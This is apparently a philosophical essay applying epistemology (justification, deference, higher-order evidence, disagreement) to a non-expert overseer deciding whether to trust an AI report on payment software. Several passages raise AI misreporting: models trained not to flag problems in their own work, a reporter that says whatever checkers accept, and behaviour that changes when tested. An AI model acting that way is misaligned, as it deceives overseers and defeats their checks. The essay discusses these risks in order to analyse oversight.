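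On June 2, 2010, the baseball pitcher Armando Galarraga was one out away from a perfect game, in which no opposing batter reaches base. Only 23 of roughly 218,000 Major League games have been perfect. The next batter hit a ground ball, and Galarraga caught the throw at first base and touched the base while the runner was still a full stride away. The umpire, Jim Joyce, ruled the runner safe. Joyce apologised after the game.

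Umpires learn to watch the base on such plays and listen for the ball hitting the glove. Henke supposes that Joyce didn't follow this rule. He then imagines a novice who stands where Joyce stood, watches in the same way, and also believes the runner is safe. The novice doesn't know the rule and isn't acting as an umpire. In Henke's view, the novice's belief is justified and Joyce's isn't, because Joyce had a duty to watch properly and didn't.

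The usual theories have trouble explaining this difference. The two men used the same method, so they were equally reliable. Joyce might have had a defeater if he had known he broke the rule, but experts follow such rules by habit and often don't notice when they break them. The case also doesn't require Joyce to have hoped or expected to see the runner safe. Henke concludes that forming an experience irresponsibly is a separate way to lose justification.

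The argument works only if the novice and Joyce differ in justification. Perhaps Joyce was just as justified and only failed in a professional duty, like a factory inspector who writes "working" on a form before testing the widget. Only one widget in a million is defective, so the inspector is justified in believing this one works and could properly tell a friend so. Henke replies that Joyce is different because he shouldn't tell a friend afterwards that the runner was safe. That seems right if Joyce has realised he didn't follow the rule, but then he has an ordinary reason for doubt. If he hasn't, Henke's verdict is much less obvious. A spectator who knew exactly how Joyce and the novice had watched the play would have no reason to trust one more than the other.

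### A lower standard for the overseer

If Henke is right, an overseer could be justified where an assessor is not. Suppose both glance at a screen showing "all 412 tests passed" and conclude that the tests ran properly. The assessor has learned to compare the running times first but didn't this time, so her belief would be unjustified. The overseer, who never learned to make that comparison, might be justified in holding the same belief.

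Henke limits the novice's advantage to everyday matters that untrained people judge well enough, such as the colour of an object or whether clouds mean rain. A patient who looks at her own X-ray and wonders whether she has gallstones should suspend judgement. Payment logs are much more like X-rays than like clouds. The overseer may be justified in believing that the screen shows "passed", but her lack of training can't justify her belief that the release is safe.

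It is also the overseer's job to approve releases, so she is more than a bystander. Henke identifies two likely sources of an expert's special duties, his knowledge and his role. Joyce had both, and Henke leaves open what to say about an incompetent umpire who doesn't know the rule. Many overseers are in that umpire's position. If the role alone creates the duty, an overseer can lose her justification by omitting a check that nobody taught her. But if the duty also requires the knowledge, a company can make its overseers' beliefs easier to justify by training them less.

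The first answer seems better for someone who accepted the job knowing what it required. If a manager gave the job to an untrained engineer, most of the blame belongs to the manager, but this doesn't make the engineer's reading of the logs any better.

This doesn't mean that expertise is usually a disadvantage. Smithies's expert birdwatcher was better justified than the novice because of what she already knew about flycatchers, whereas Henke's verdict concerns an expert who failed to use his expertise. An overseer who hears that the assessor approves of a release should therefore ask whether the assessor did her usual checks.

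### What an overseer must believe about her grounds

Leite combines parts of both positions. He uses "warrant" for something that counts in favour of a belief and is reliably connected to the truth. He grants that some warrants are immediate, meaning they don't depend on having reasons to believe anything else. For example, seeing a hand may give a person immediate warrant for believing there is a hand in front of her. But Leite thinks an adult who consciously bases a belief on some ground must also meet a demand of responsibility to be justified in holding the belief.

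He gives the example of someone who thinks her headache will soon lift because she has just taken ibuprofen. If somebody asks her whether ibuprofen relieves pain in human beings at all, it would be irresponsible to reply that she has no opinion about that, but that her headache will lift because she took some. In general, if she considers a possibility that she recognises would make her ground worthless, she must justifiably believe that it isn't the case.

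The overseer bases her belief that nobody will receive a double refund on a test that passed. If a colleague asks whether the test contacted the database, she can't responsibly say, "I have no idea, but it passed, so we're fine." She needs a justified belief that the test contacted the database. This demand is weaker than BonJour's because Leite doesn't require her to have established the point beforehand or from independent evidence.

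Leite's rule covers only possibilities that the person considers, so an overseer who never wonders about the database satisfies it more easily than a thoughtful colleague does. Leite sees this problem and allows that a person may also be at fault if she knows that some possibility would undermine her ground but fails to "put two and two together". Even this wider rule wouldn't apply to an overseer who doesn't know that tests of this kind need a database.

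Leite's view also rules out one way of becoming confident in a reporter. Some philosophers, including James Pryor, think a person can reason from the experience of seeing a hand to the belief that she has a hand, and from there to the belief that she is not a bodiless spirit being deceived by a demon. Leite objects that while she is considering the demon, she can't responsibly take the first step unless she already has a justified belief that there isn't one. An overseer who was wondering whether a report was deceptive would make the same mistake if she reasoned that the report seemed right, so the release was safe, so the report had not deceived her.

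### From believing to acting

Overseers also have to act on what they believe. In *Defeating Phenomenal Conservatism*, Clayton Littlejohn argues that Huemer's phenomenal conservatism has terrible consequences when people do this. He imagines terrorists, isolated from other cultures, to whom it seems that God commands them to kill innocent people. They have no defeaters, so phenomenal conservatism appears to allow that they could justifiably believe they ought to kill. Littlejohn adds the principle that anyone who justifiably judges that she should do something is justified in doing it. Together, phenomenal conservatism and this principle imply that the terrorists act justifiably.

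Huemer believes in objective moral standards and would reject that conclusion, so he probably has to reject the principle. Littlejohn illustrates a drawback of rejecting it through the example of Tom, a pilot ordered to bomb a munitions factory near a hospital. An adviser tells Tom he should consider the bombing a necessary evil. After the raid, the same adviser says that Tom believed what he should have believed but should not have flown. Littlejohn finds it strange that Tom should have believed he ought to fly but should not have done so.

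Littlejohn also thinks that rejecting the principle would weaken Huemer's case for his own view. Huemer argued that it is irrational to believe one of two claims and not the other when they seem equally worthy of belief. Littlejohn points out that it sounds just as irrational to perform one of two acts and not the other when both seem equally obligatory. If the first observation shows that justified belief depends on how things seem, the second should show the same about justified action.

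Huemer's point that higher stakes call for more inquiry doesn't remove the objection, because Littlejohn's terrorists could deliberate carefully and killing could still seem right to them.

An overseer can be justified in believing that a release is safe and still be wrong to approve it now. Suppose she is reasonably 95% confident that it is safe, a flaw would cost $200,000, and a second review would catch half of such flaws. The review would save an average of 5% × 50% × $200,000, or $5,000, so she should order it if it costs $1,000. If a flaw would cost only $500, the same review would save an average of $12.50 and wouldn't be worth ordering.

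Evidentialists can accept all of this. They deny only that skipping the second review would make her belief unjustified.

### Objections she has not read

Evidentialists hold that the unread comment does not defeat the overseer's justification, just as Harman's unopened letters left the belief about Donald justified. Feldman and Conee discuss a train passenger who has woken from a nap and not yet opened his eyes. He could see the landscape by opening them, but he doesn't yet have that evidence. On their view, it also makes no difference that the overseer could open the thread with one click.

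John Gibbons disagrees. In his example, he believes there is cream cheese in the fridge and overlooks an easily visible note from his partner saying they have run out. He thinks the note defeats his belief even though he hasn't seen it. Philosophers call this a "normative" defeater, a fact that a person should know and that would give her grounds for doubt if she did.

Sanford Goldberg connects what a person should have known to her social role and what others can properly expect of her. If the company relies on reviewers to read the thread, the overseer had a responsibility to read it. In a passage Henke quotes, Goldberg says that failing to meet such a responsibility defeats a belief only if meeting it would have left the person without adequate support for the belief. So the overseer is unjustified if the thread contained the assessor's objection, but she keeps her justification if the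 only comment was "Looks fine to me."

Henke thinks the content of the thread shouldn't matter. On this view, if an overseer had a duty to read the thread and didn't, her belief is unjustified whatever the comments said. This makes a good rule for a company, because a manager can check whether an overseer opened the thread without working out whether the comments were correct. But it seems too harsh as an account of justification. Most people neglect something they should have read, and it would be odd if an unread "Looks fine to me" could remove the justification for a belief with excellent support. Goldberg's condition avoids this problem, but it has a drawback too, since two equally careless overseers with the same evidence can differ in justification because of what somebody else happened to write.

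Nathan Ballantyne argues that when a person knows there is evidence she hasn't seen, that knowledge can itself give her a reason for doubt, even if she can't say what the evidence is. An overseer who sees "14 unread comments" beside a release is in this situation. The number is strong evidence of a fault if assessors at her company normally comment only when they find one, but weak evidence if they comment on everything.

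Feldman and Conee could agree, because the number is now part of her evidence. They said something similar about the physicist who notices that a colleague objects. So the dispute is mainly about an overseer who doesn't know there are comments to read. Goldberg can say that she should have known about them and is unjustified, while Feldman and Conee would say she is justified but perhaps negligent.

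### Objections nobody has made

If no assessor has looked at the release, the overseer hasn't missed a comment, but she could have asked for one. Goldman considered a principle that a belief is unjustified if a more reliable method available to the person would have led her to a different attitude. He excluded gathering new evidence from the available methods, because a belief can surely sometimes be justified even if further investigation would have changed it. Without a limit like this, very few beliefs would be justified, since there is nearly always another expert to ask or another test to run.

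*Epistemic Responsibility* (1994), a doctoral thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, holds that a person can't know something if she is irresponsible in believing it. It also holds that responsibility sometimes, but not always, requires her to investigate her methods even when nothing is wrong with them.

Christensen was right that the mere possibility of disagreement isn't enough to undermine a belief. But Goldberg's view seems to imply that an objection nobody has made can still count against the overseer's belief if her role required her to consult an assessor and the assessor would have raised it.

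### When she must look for an assessor

An overseer's role most clearly obliges her to consult a more capable assessor when others will treat her approval as a sign that the release is safe, she knows she can't judge the evidence for its safety, and a suitable assessor is available at a reasonable cost. If her job is only to check that the reporter has filled in every section of a form, she may have no such duty, but then the company shouldn't treat her signature as evidence about refunds.

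Sometimes no suitable assessor exists, perhaps because the reporter is better at this work than anyone the company could ask. Feldman and Conee quote Kornblith's remark that having justified beliefs is "simply doing the best one can" with one's innate endowment. This may suggest that an overseer who has tried everything is justified in believing the report. They reply that some standards are beyond people's reach, just as most students can't earn an A from certain teachers. If the overseer's evidence doesn't support believing that the release is safe, trying hard doesn't change that. Kornblith could agree in this case, because the best the overseer can do may be to suspend judgement.

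Doug's situation shows why the absence of an assessor shouldn't reassure the overseer. He did everything he could with the evidence that reached him, but his conclusion was false because other people controlled that evidence. If the reporter chose the logs the overseer read, she could make the same kind of error, though her diligence would protect her from blame. She can make a responsible decision without believing the release is safe. For example, she could try the change on 50 customers, compare their refunds with the bank's records, and write in the approval that nobody able to interpret the logs has checked them.

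## When may an overseer rely on an AI report that she cannot assess?

An overseer who can't interpret payment logs may still have a good reason to believe a report about them, because she may know something about the reporter. People often rely on doctors and car mechanics in this way. Suppose no assessor has looked at the release yet, and the overseer knows she can't judge the report's reasoning. Any justification for believing the report must then come from what she knows about its source.

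### Relying on someone else's reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that a person can have good reasons to believe a claim without having any evidence for it herself. She needs good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. He thinks this is possible even if she has never investigated the question, could never learn to, and can't understand the expert's evidence. Otherwise, he says, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society came to know more.

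Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting its data, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

A chain of trust like this must end with someone who has the evidence. Otherwise ten managers could approve the refund software because each reasonably believed that someone had checked for double payments, when nobody had.

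Hardwig admits that it is hard for a layman to tell who is an expert. Asking good questions exposes only the more obvious frauds, and a patient who suspects that her doctor is incompetent generally can't be sure without knowing what doctors know. She can ask other doctors, but then she is relying on them.

Hardwig thinks the overseer should usually defer once she has identified an expert. She can raise objections, but only the expert can judge whether they are good, and she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to her. She may reasonably refuse to defer if she has grounds to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer, or won't admit a mistake. Hardwig says such grounds matter more to laymen than to the expert's colleagues, who can test the argument. Greenblatt offers a ground of this kind, claiming that training discourages AI models from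 pointing out problems in their own work.

### Should the report replace her own reasons?

Philosophers disagree about what an overseer should do with her own opinion once she has recognised an authority. According to the preemption view, which Linda Zagzebski defends, the authority's judgement replaces the overseer's own reasons. According to the total evidence view, the overseer adds the authority's judgement to her own reasons, though the judgement may count for much more. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies both views to AI systems that are reliably better than their users at some kind of question.

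The main argument for preemption, which Lange traces to Joseph Raz and Zagzebski, is about track records. If the authority is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its answer every time, and giving weight to your own opinion can only make you less accurate.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the strength of this argument. Suppose the reporter is right about 90% of releases and an engineer about 70%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 releases, both will be right on 63, only the reporter on 27, only the engineer on 7, and neither on 3. If the engineer always adopts the reporter's answer, she will be right 90 times. If she follows her own opinion in a random half of their 34 disagreements, she will be right 80 times.

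The engineer should still treat her own opinion as evidence, even if she never overrules the reporter. The reporter is right 63 times out of 66 (about 95%) when she and the reporter agree, but only 27 times out of 34 (about 79%) when they disagree. If she discarded her opinion, she would be 90% confident in both cases and would miss the chance to order further checks on the releases where they disagreed.

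This advantage disappears for an overseer who can only guess. If her opinion is right half the time, the reporter is right 90% of the time whether she agrees with it or not. The two views therefore lead to nearly the same decisions about reports she can't assess at all, unless she knows something the reporter doesn't.

Lange rejects preemption for AI because he thinks that the usual objections to it become stronger there:

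- An authority may not have considered everything its audience knows. Lange thinks an AI system's general success could lead users to assume that it has.
- People whose community has taught them to trust a bad authority may never find out, and AI systems can also influence what their users see.
- A doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis has no reasons left to think with.

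He adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt that might warn a user. This is truer of image classifiers than of language models, which can write out their reasoning and express doubts. The overseer would still need to know whether a model expresses more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong.

Lange proposes that a user should normally defer to such a system, but should withhold or reconsider her deference when the claim lies outside the system's validated domain, when there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees, or when she has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Disagreement raises the further problem of choosing between the two sources.

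An overseer who can't read logs could still be in the last situation. Suppose the company's bank told her yesterday that it was changing how it numbers refunds, and nobody has told the reporter. She can see that the change might matter without understanding the code. Lange suggests that a user can ask the system for a new assessment or weigh the new reason herself. The first option seems better for someone who couldn't say what the change would do.

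When none of these situations arises, Lange's user does what a preemptionist would do. But she keeps thinking about the question, so she is more likely to notice when one does. Lange also argues that this would help experts keep their skills and give people an epistemic as well as a moral reason to oversee AI. Preserving skills is a good reason for a company to adopt his policy, but it doesn't show that an overseer who follows it will have more accurate beliefs about today's release.

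He thinks few current AI systems meet his standard for deference. Some narrow medical imaging systems come close, because they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and doctors have a way to question odd results.

### Deferring and expecting accuracy

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical account of deference for people who express their confidence as probabilities. You defer to an expert in this sense if, whatever decision you face, you would rather use the expert's probabilities than your own. The paper compares this to giving the expert power of attorney. The expert supplies only the probabilities, and you still decide what counts as a good outcome.

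An older principle required you to adopt whatever probability the expert has. This fails for experts who doubt their own expertise. Suppose an AI system is 80% confident that it is the best judge of refund software. If you assume that it is the best judge and copy all its opinions, you must be both certain that it is the best judge and only 80% confident of it. Dorst and colleagues replace this principle with a weaker one. If you learn only that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least a certain number, your own estimate should then be at least that number too. In symbols, where E is your expectation, X is any quantity and t is any number:

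E(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

They prove that you meet this condition exactly when you would let the expert's probabilities settle every decision, and exactly when you expect the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable in their sense if you always expect your own estimate to score better than any other particular number, so you have no incentive to misreport it.

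The best-known measure of this kind is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a probability and the truth, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It is a penalty, so lower is better. Suppose 480 of 800 releases are safe. An overseer who can't tell them apart gives each a 60% chance of being safe. She is calibrated, meaning that the things she considers 60% likely happen 60% of the time. Her average penalty is:

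0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24

The reporter gives 500 of the releases a 90% chance of being safe, and 450 of these are safe. It gives the other 300 a 10% chance, and 30 of these are safe. So it is calibrated too, but it distinguishes between releases much better than she does. Its average penalty on the first group is:

0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

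The penalty on the second group is also 0.09.

The reporter's greater accuracy leads to better decisions. If approving a safe release earns $1,000 and approving an unsafe one costs $2,000, approval is worthwhile only if the release is more than two-thirds likely to be safe. The overseer would reject all 800 releases based on her own figure of 60%, and earn nothing. If she used the reporter's figures instead, she would approve 500 and earn 450 × $1,000 − 50 × $2,000 = $350,000.

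A better Brier score alone doesn't justify deferring, as Dorst and colleagues emphasise. Suppose the reporter is overconfident and gives the first 500 releases a 99% chance of being safe, though still only 450 are. Its average penalty over all 800 releases rises only slightly, to about 0.095. But suppose an unsafe release now costs $20,000, so approving a release is worthwhile only if the release is more than about 95% likely to be safe. If the overseer relied on the reporter's figures, she would approve the 500 releases and lose $550,000, whereas she would reject them all and lose nothing if she used her own uninformed estimate of 60%. An accuracy measure that gave most weight to probabilities around 95% would have exposed the problem.

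If the overseer knew that only 90% of the releases the reporter rated 99% likely to be safe were safe, she could read its "99%" as 90%. She would then be using the reporter's figure as evidence, as she should on the total evidence view, and would do at least as well as if she adopted or ignored it.

An overseer can also limit her deference to one kind of question, so she could defer to the reporter about invoices but not about refunds. The theorems connect her willingness to defer with the accuracy she expects, but she still needs a justification for expecting that accuracy.

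### Reliability without understanding

One possible justification comes from the philosophy of computer simulations. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) adapt Paul Humphreys's term "epistemically opaque". They call a process opaque to a person if she can't access and check all the steps that support its result. Someone who understood a computer's hardware could account for every step of a program that printed "hello world", but most scientific simulations have too many steps for anyone to check.

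If people had to check every step, scientists would not be justified in believing most simulation results. Durán and Formanek defend "computational reliabilism", the view that scientists are justified in believing the results of a simulation if it is a reliable process. Since they can't establish this by following the computation, they have to use evidence from outside it. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such evidence:

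- verification and validation, which roughly mean checking that the program computes what its designers intended and comparing its results with the world;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result survives changes in the assumptions or the model;
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the knowledge of the experts who build and use the simulation.

A company could collect similar evidence about its reporter. It could plant known faults in old releases and count how many the reporter finds, or give it the same logs in a different order and see whether its verdict changes. The overseer could understand the results of these tests without understanding the logs.

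Durán and Formanek think much of their account could extend to other uses of computers if the right methods for establishing reliability are available. This requirement is hard for an AI reporter to meet. Scientists often build a simulation from equations they have tested separately, which gives them some reason to trust it in new conditions. Nobody wrote down the rules that a language model uses to judge refund logs, so the overseer depends much more on the model's track record.

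Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that language models can be reliable in roughly this sense, but argues that they only pass on information whose basis people have already established. That claim doesn't fit a report on this morning's logs, because the report may contain conclusions that nobody had reached before. Hila also worries that people who accept correct answers without understanding them end up with less well justified beliefs. This is more plausible, since the overseer would be better justified if she understood the logs. But if she can't understand them, she may have to either trust a reliable reporter or guess.

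### Can a machine give testimony?

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that an AI system's output by itself gives nobody a reason to believe anything. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it and acting on it. In one of his examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but hasn't really made the claim, because the child doesn't understand that a fire is a reason to grab a favourite toy and flee. Sparrow and Flenady think machines can't make claims either, because machines can't be responsible for what they do. They conclude that a person must vouch for a machine's output before anyone can use it as a justification.

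They compare AI systems to Brandom's parrot, which has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. Brandom accepts that we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as we can draw a conclusion from a photocell. But the parrot isn't describing anything, and we can't hold it to account if it is wrong.

This example seems to undermine their stronger conclusion. Someone who knows that the parrot is reliable has a reason to believe that there is something red nearby, whether or not the parrot is responsible for anything. Sparrow and Flenady answer that she is responsible for drawing this conclusion. They also allow that a person may be able to vouch for a machine without a full explanation of how it works, if someone with a record of sound judgement has observed it to be reliable over time. That is close to what Durán and Formanek recommend, so the disagreement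 is mostly about who must answer for the belief.

The objection does affect how Hardwig's account applies to AI, because he required the expert to have good reasons. If the AI has no reasons of its own, the overseer needs grounds to believe that its outputs match the facts, as she would with a thermometer. She also loses a reason she often has to trust human specialists, who may lose their jobs or licences if they sign a false safety report.

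Someone still has to be responsible for the release. Sparrow and Flenady warn that it can be unjust to hold a person responsible for outputs she could not verify, and an overseer who signs the approval could easily be in that position. It would be fairer for the team that tested the reporter to vouch for its accuracy on certain kinds of release, and for the overseer to be responsible only for using it on those kinds.

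### From questions she can check to questions she can't

A track record has a serious weakness as a reason for trust, because the overseer compiles it from questions whose answers she can find out but needs it for the others. Suppose the reporter has been right in 300 reports that she checked, but 280 of them were about simple matters such as whether a web page loads. She has learned very little about whether it can detect double refunds.

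This weakness is less serious when she can't follow the reasoning but will eventually see the result. Most people couldn't check a weather forecaster's calculations, but they can see whether it rained. An overseer who can't read logs can count double refunds in the bank's records a month later. After enough releases, she will have a record of how often reports were right about the kind of claim she can't assess in advance. But this record includes only mistakes that come to light. If a flaw underpaid each customer by one cent and nobody noticed, she would count the report as correct.

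The overseer could pay specialists to thoroughly investigate a random sample of reports for hidden mistakes. Because the sample is random, it will differ from the other reports only by chance. If 5% of the reports were wrong, and the specialists never missed an error, the probability of finding no errors in a sample of 60 would be 0.95^60, or just under 5%. So finding no errors would be good evidence that fewer than 5% were wrong. But this method won't work for reports that no available specialist can assess.

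When an overseer cannot assess a report, she has to extrapolate from easier ones, so it helps to know how the AI's accuracy changes as the work gets harder. If it was wrong about 1% of small code changes, 3% of medium ones and 9% of large ones, its overall error rate might be only 2% because most changes are small, but it would be a mistake to expect 2% on the largest change it had ever attempted. If the error rate stayed at 1% for every size, she would have a better reason to trust it on a slightly larger change.

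An overseer may also be unable to tell from a long record of correct reports whether the reporter says what is true or whatever its checkers will accept. On questions where the checkers can find the right answer, both policies produce the same reports. Suppose she starts out 80% confident that the reporter follows the first policy. After a thousand correct reports on such questions, she should still be 80% confident. To tell the policies apart, she needs either cases where the checkers would have accepted a wrong answer and someone later discovered the truth, or independent evidence about how the reporter works.

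Other changes can make the record less relevant. The developer may have updated the model since the company compiled the record, or the reporter may now be working with an unfamiliar payment system. If the reporter can detect when it is being tested, its results on planted faults may not show how it behaves the rest of the time.

Lange's advice not to defer outside a system's validated domain is sensible, but an overseer may not be able to tell where that domain ends. A new change to the refund code might look just like the 50 changes the reporter has already judged correctly. A specialist might see that this one also affects what happens when two requests arrive at the same time, which is a different and harder problem. The overseer could ask the reporter whether the new change resembles the old ones, but she would have to take its answer on trust as well. Asking a specialist would be better,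 and the specialist could probably answer much more quickly than he could assess the whole release.

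## How much trust should survive when a more capable assessor disagrees?

Suppose an AI assessor now looks at the release and answers "unsafe" without explaining why. The assessor is better than the overseer at reading payment logs. The overseer had believed the report because she had read it and the logs and found nothing wrong, and because the reporter had a good record. The assessor's answer bears on both reasons, since it suggests that she misread the evidence and gives her a second source that contradicts the reporter. Philosophers have mostly treated these two problems separately.

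### Evidence about her own reasoning

The assessor's objection gives the overseer higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well she reasoned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of Aisha, a pilot who correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Her altitude doesn't affect how much fuel she has, but it would seem reckless to carry on over the Pacific.

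Richard Feldman argues that this differs from ordinary undercutting. The factory visitor who learns about the red lights can still say she responded sensibly to how the widgets looked, but Aisha now has to doubt whether her gauges ever supported her conclusion. The overseer has to doubt her reading of the logs in the same way.

The overseer's situation differs from Aisha's in one respect. The risk of hypoxia gives Aisha no reason to think she is short of fuel, so at most it leaves her unsure. The assessor's verdict is also testimony about the release, so it could lead the overseer to think the release is probably unsafe.

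### Must the belief yield?

Christensen and Sophie Horowitz think that Aisha must become less confident. Otherwise she could argue that since the gauges show enough fuel, and she concluded that there was enough, hypoxia can't have affected her. Horowitz adds that if Aisha may keep her belief while doubting her reasoning, she may do so on every flight. After 20 flights she could credit herself with 20 correct calculations and conclude that she is immune to hypoxia, without ever having measured the fuel. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping", which means using a method's own results to establish that the method is reliable.

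The main objection comes from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. Suppose Aisha's gauges and maps logically guarantee that she has enough fuel. They still guarantee it after she checks her altitude, and it seems that a rational person should believe whatever her evidence guarantees. If rationality also requires her to suspend judgement, she must break one of its rules. We could add an exception for pilots at high altitude, but a person can also receive misleading evidence about whether an exception applies.

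Another difficulty is that the view that people should always give ground to a trusted advisor can lead to incoherent advice when the advisor rejects that view. Elga (2007) concedes this in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, but he would exempt only disputes about how to respond to disagreement and keep the view for other subjects. The view would therefore still apply to an overseer whose dispute is about refunds.

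Michael Titelbaum thinks that someone who has reasoned correctly should keep her conclusion and reject a misleading warning that she made a mistake. He starts from the claim that it is irrational to believe something while also believing that your evidence doesn't support it, a combination known as epistemic akrasia. From this he infers that a rational person can't be wrong about what rationality requires of her.

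This is little help to the overseer. She misjudged what the double-payment test showed, so she has no correct reasoning to protect. If she had been right and the assessor wrong, Titelbaum could have defended her for standing firm, but she cannot tell which situation she is in.

Lasonen-Aarnio's own answer is that both attitudes can be justified at once. The gauges justify Aisha in believing she has enough fuel, and her altitude justifies her in believing she probably reasoned badly. This answer takes all of her evidence into account, but it allows her to think, "I have enough fuel, though my evidence probably doesn't show that I do," which sounds absurd.

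A case from Timothy Williamson suggests that a level of confidence can sometimes be reasonable even when the person holding it knows that it may be too high and can't be too low. Chloe looks at an unmarked clock whose minute hand is at 20 minutes past. She should think that 20 is the most likely position, but she can't rule out 19 or 21. If the hand were at 19 or 21, she should be less confident in 20 than she is. So she can work out that her confidence in 20 may be too high and can't be too low, even though it is exactly what it should be.

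*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) describes Lasonen-Aarnio's argument that someone who keeps a belief despite a credible warning shows a bad disposition, even if the belief is justified. Such warnings are usually right, so people who habitually ignore them do worse than people who heed them. Ignoring only the misleading ones would be better still, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks people can't normally do this, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect.

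Christensen and Lasonen-Aarnio would therefore both criticise an overseer who ignored the assessor. They disagree about whether her belief could still be justified if she had read the logs correctly.

### Judging the assessor fairly

How far the overseer's confidence should fall depends on how likely the assessor is to be right, and she could easily bias that judgement by assuming the disputed claim is true. *From Independence to Conciliationism* describes a person who reasons that since her claim is true, anyone who disagrees is wrong, so the disagreement gives her no reason for doubt.

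Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, defends a principle called Independence, which requires a person to assess a dissenter's credentials without relying on her own initial reasoning about the disputed matter. Suppose an overseer concludes that a release is safe because the tests passed, and a more capable assessor disagrees. Under Independence, she can't use that reasoning to conclude that the assessor is mistaken, but she can consider how often the assessor has been right before and whether it had the complete logs for this build.

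Thomas Kelly objects that Independence makes rationality too easy. Someone could botch her reasoning completely, set it aside when a colleague disagreed, and count as perfectly rational. Christensen replies that she is still less rational than someone who made no mistake.

It is also hard to say exactly what a person must set aside. Christensen (2018) acknowledges that the idea has several problems. A strict version that required people to give up every belief they had no independent reason to trust would lead to widespread scepticism. He and Katia Vavova prefer a version on which a person must revise her belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. On that version, the overseer needn't revise her belief much when an assessor she knows nothing about disagrees, but she should when the assessor is one that found the last three faults.

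Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, turns this idea into a rule about probabilities. The overseer should set aside her reasoning about this release and ask how likely she would have thought she was to be right if she had known only that this assessor would disagree in these circumstances. She should now give that same probability to being right. Elga calls this the equal weight view because it gives 50% when the two parties are equally good judges, but it also covers advisors who are better or worse.

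Elga's main argument is about bootstrapping. Imagine that you and a friend watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. You think you are equally good judges, and nobody tells you the results. If you could be 70% confident in your own verdict each time you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you would expect to have been right in about 70, and could conclude that you were the better judge. Elga thinks this is absurd, because comparing your verdicts can't show who made the mistakes. An overseer would be doing something similar if she counted ten disputes as ten errors by the assessor without investigating any of the releases.

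How much trust should survive a disagreement can depend heavily on the circumstances. In an example that Elga takes from Christensen, two friends divide a modest restaurant bill, and one calculates a share of $28 and the other $280. The first can reasonably favour his own answer, because he would have expected beforehand that an answer that seemed insane to him would probably be wrong. An overseer should be careful with this reasoning, because the assessor's verdicts may often have seemed absurd to her and turned out to be correct. In that case, the fact that a new verdict seems absurd is no reason to dismiss it.

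She might also know something the assessor doesn't, such as the bank's change to its refund numbers. On Elga's account, someone who trusts an advisor's judgement should then adopt the view the advisor would hold if the advisor also had that information.

### How likely is a disputed report to be right?

Suppose that reports of this kind are right 90% of the time. The assessor reaches the correct verdict 95% of the time, whether the report is right or wrong, and its errors are independent of the reporter's. Out of 1,000 reports, 900 will be right, and the assessor will wrongly dispute 5% of those, or 45. It will correctly dispute 95 of the 100 that are wrong. The probability that a disputed report is right is therefore:

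45 / (45 + 95) = 45 / 140 ≈ 32%

When an assessor that is 95% accurate disagrees with the report, the overseer's confidence in the report should fall from 90% to 32%. It should stay above 5%, the assessor's error rate, because the reporter's good record is also evidence that the report is right. If the assessor were as accurate as the reporter, confidence should fall only to 50%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the assessor disputes every report, whatever the evidence. Its developers might have rewarded it for finding flaws and never penalised it for inventing them. In 800 of 1,000 such cases, on average, the assessor would be judging the evidence. It would dispute 36 of the 720 correct reports and 76 of the 80 wrong ones. In the other 200 cases it would dispute all 180 correct reports and all 20 wrong ones. That makes 216 correct reports and 96 wrong ones:

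216 / (216 + 96) = 216 / 312 ≈ 69%

So a one-in-five suspicion about the assessor is enough to make the report more likely right than wrong. Fortunately, the overseer can test this suspicion cheaply by giving the assessor a few old releases that turned out to be sound. If it approves even one of them, it doesn't dispute everything, and the figure goes back to 32%. (This assumes that it behaves the same way when someone is testing it.)

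The calculation also assumes that the assessor is equally accurate about right and wrong reports, but its 50 mistakes in 1,000 could be divided differently between them. If all 50 were faults it missed, it would never dispute a correct report, so every disputed report would be wrong. If all 50 were false alarms, it would dispute 150 reports, and 50 of those, or 33%, would be right.

The 90% also has to apply to this kind of release. If the reporter were right about only 70% of changes that affect the database, a disputed report on one of them would have only an 11% chance of being right. The figures would change again if the two systems tended to make the same mistakes.

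### Choosing between two experts

An overseer may not have figures like these. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice who has no opinion of her own that she trusts could justifiably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge the two experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

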